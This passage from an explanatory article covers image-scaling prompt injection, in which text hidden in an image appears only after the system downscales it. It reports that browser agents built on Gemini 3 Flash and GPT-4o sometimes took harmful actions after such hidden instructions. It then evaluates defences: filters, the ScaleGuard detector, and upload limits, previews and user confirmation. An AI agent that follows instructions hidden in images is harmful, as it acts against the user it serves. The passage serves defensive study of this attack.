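| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The attack therefore works mainly when the image is shrunk a great deal, as expected for text in coarse patterns. Milder shrinking preserves most of the fine detail that hides the text from the model at full size.

Zhao and colleagues also put the images on web pages and had two models operate a browser. Gemini 3 Flash detected the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from 37.33% with the baseline, but took a harmful action in only 4.00%, up from 2.33%. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.67% to 3.67%. With 300 cases per model, the increases in harmful actions amount to five cases for Gemini 3 Flash and six for GPT-4o, which could easily be chance.

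This is consistent with the demonstrations by Trail of Bits, because they identified each product's resizing filter and built images for it, while Zhao and colleagues' attacker knew nothing about the preprocessing. Most of the models in these studies already have successors, but a better model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the image is resized before the model receives it.

In a separate test on 100 images with a smaller model, area averaging and a 3 × 3 pixel median filter each lowered the success rate only from 68% to 67%. The median filter that Quiring and colleagues proposed would be much wider, covering 16 × 16 pixels at this reduction, but it would probably preserve coarse patterns too.

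Zhao and colleagues did better with a detector called ScaleGuard. It compares the full-size image with nine shrunken versions and rejects the image if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. On 70 attack images, it reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and it rejected none of 70 harmless images. After the attacker adapted to it once, it still reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on another 40 images. These rates depend heavily on what counts as success, however. When the model had to reproduce the hidden text exactly, the success rate on the same 70 attack images was only 15.7% without the detector and 5.7% with it.

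Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the image that the model receives. A preview would expose hidden text or a wolf, but not adversarial noise, which is just as hard to see in the small image. The company also recommends that systems require the user's confirmation before any sensitive action that text in an image could trigger, which would help even if the user overlooked the text in the preview.
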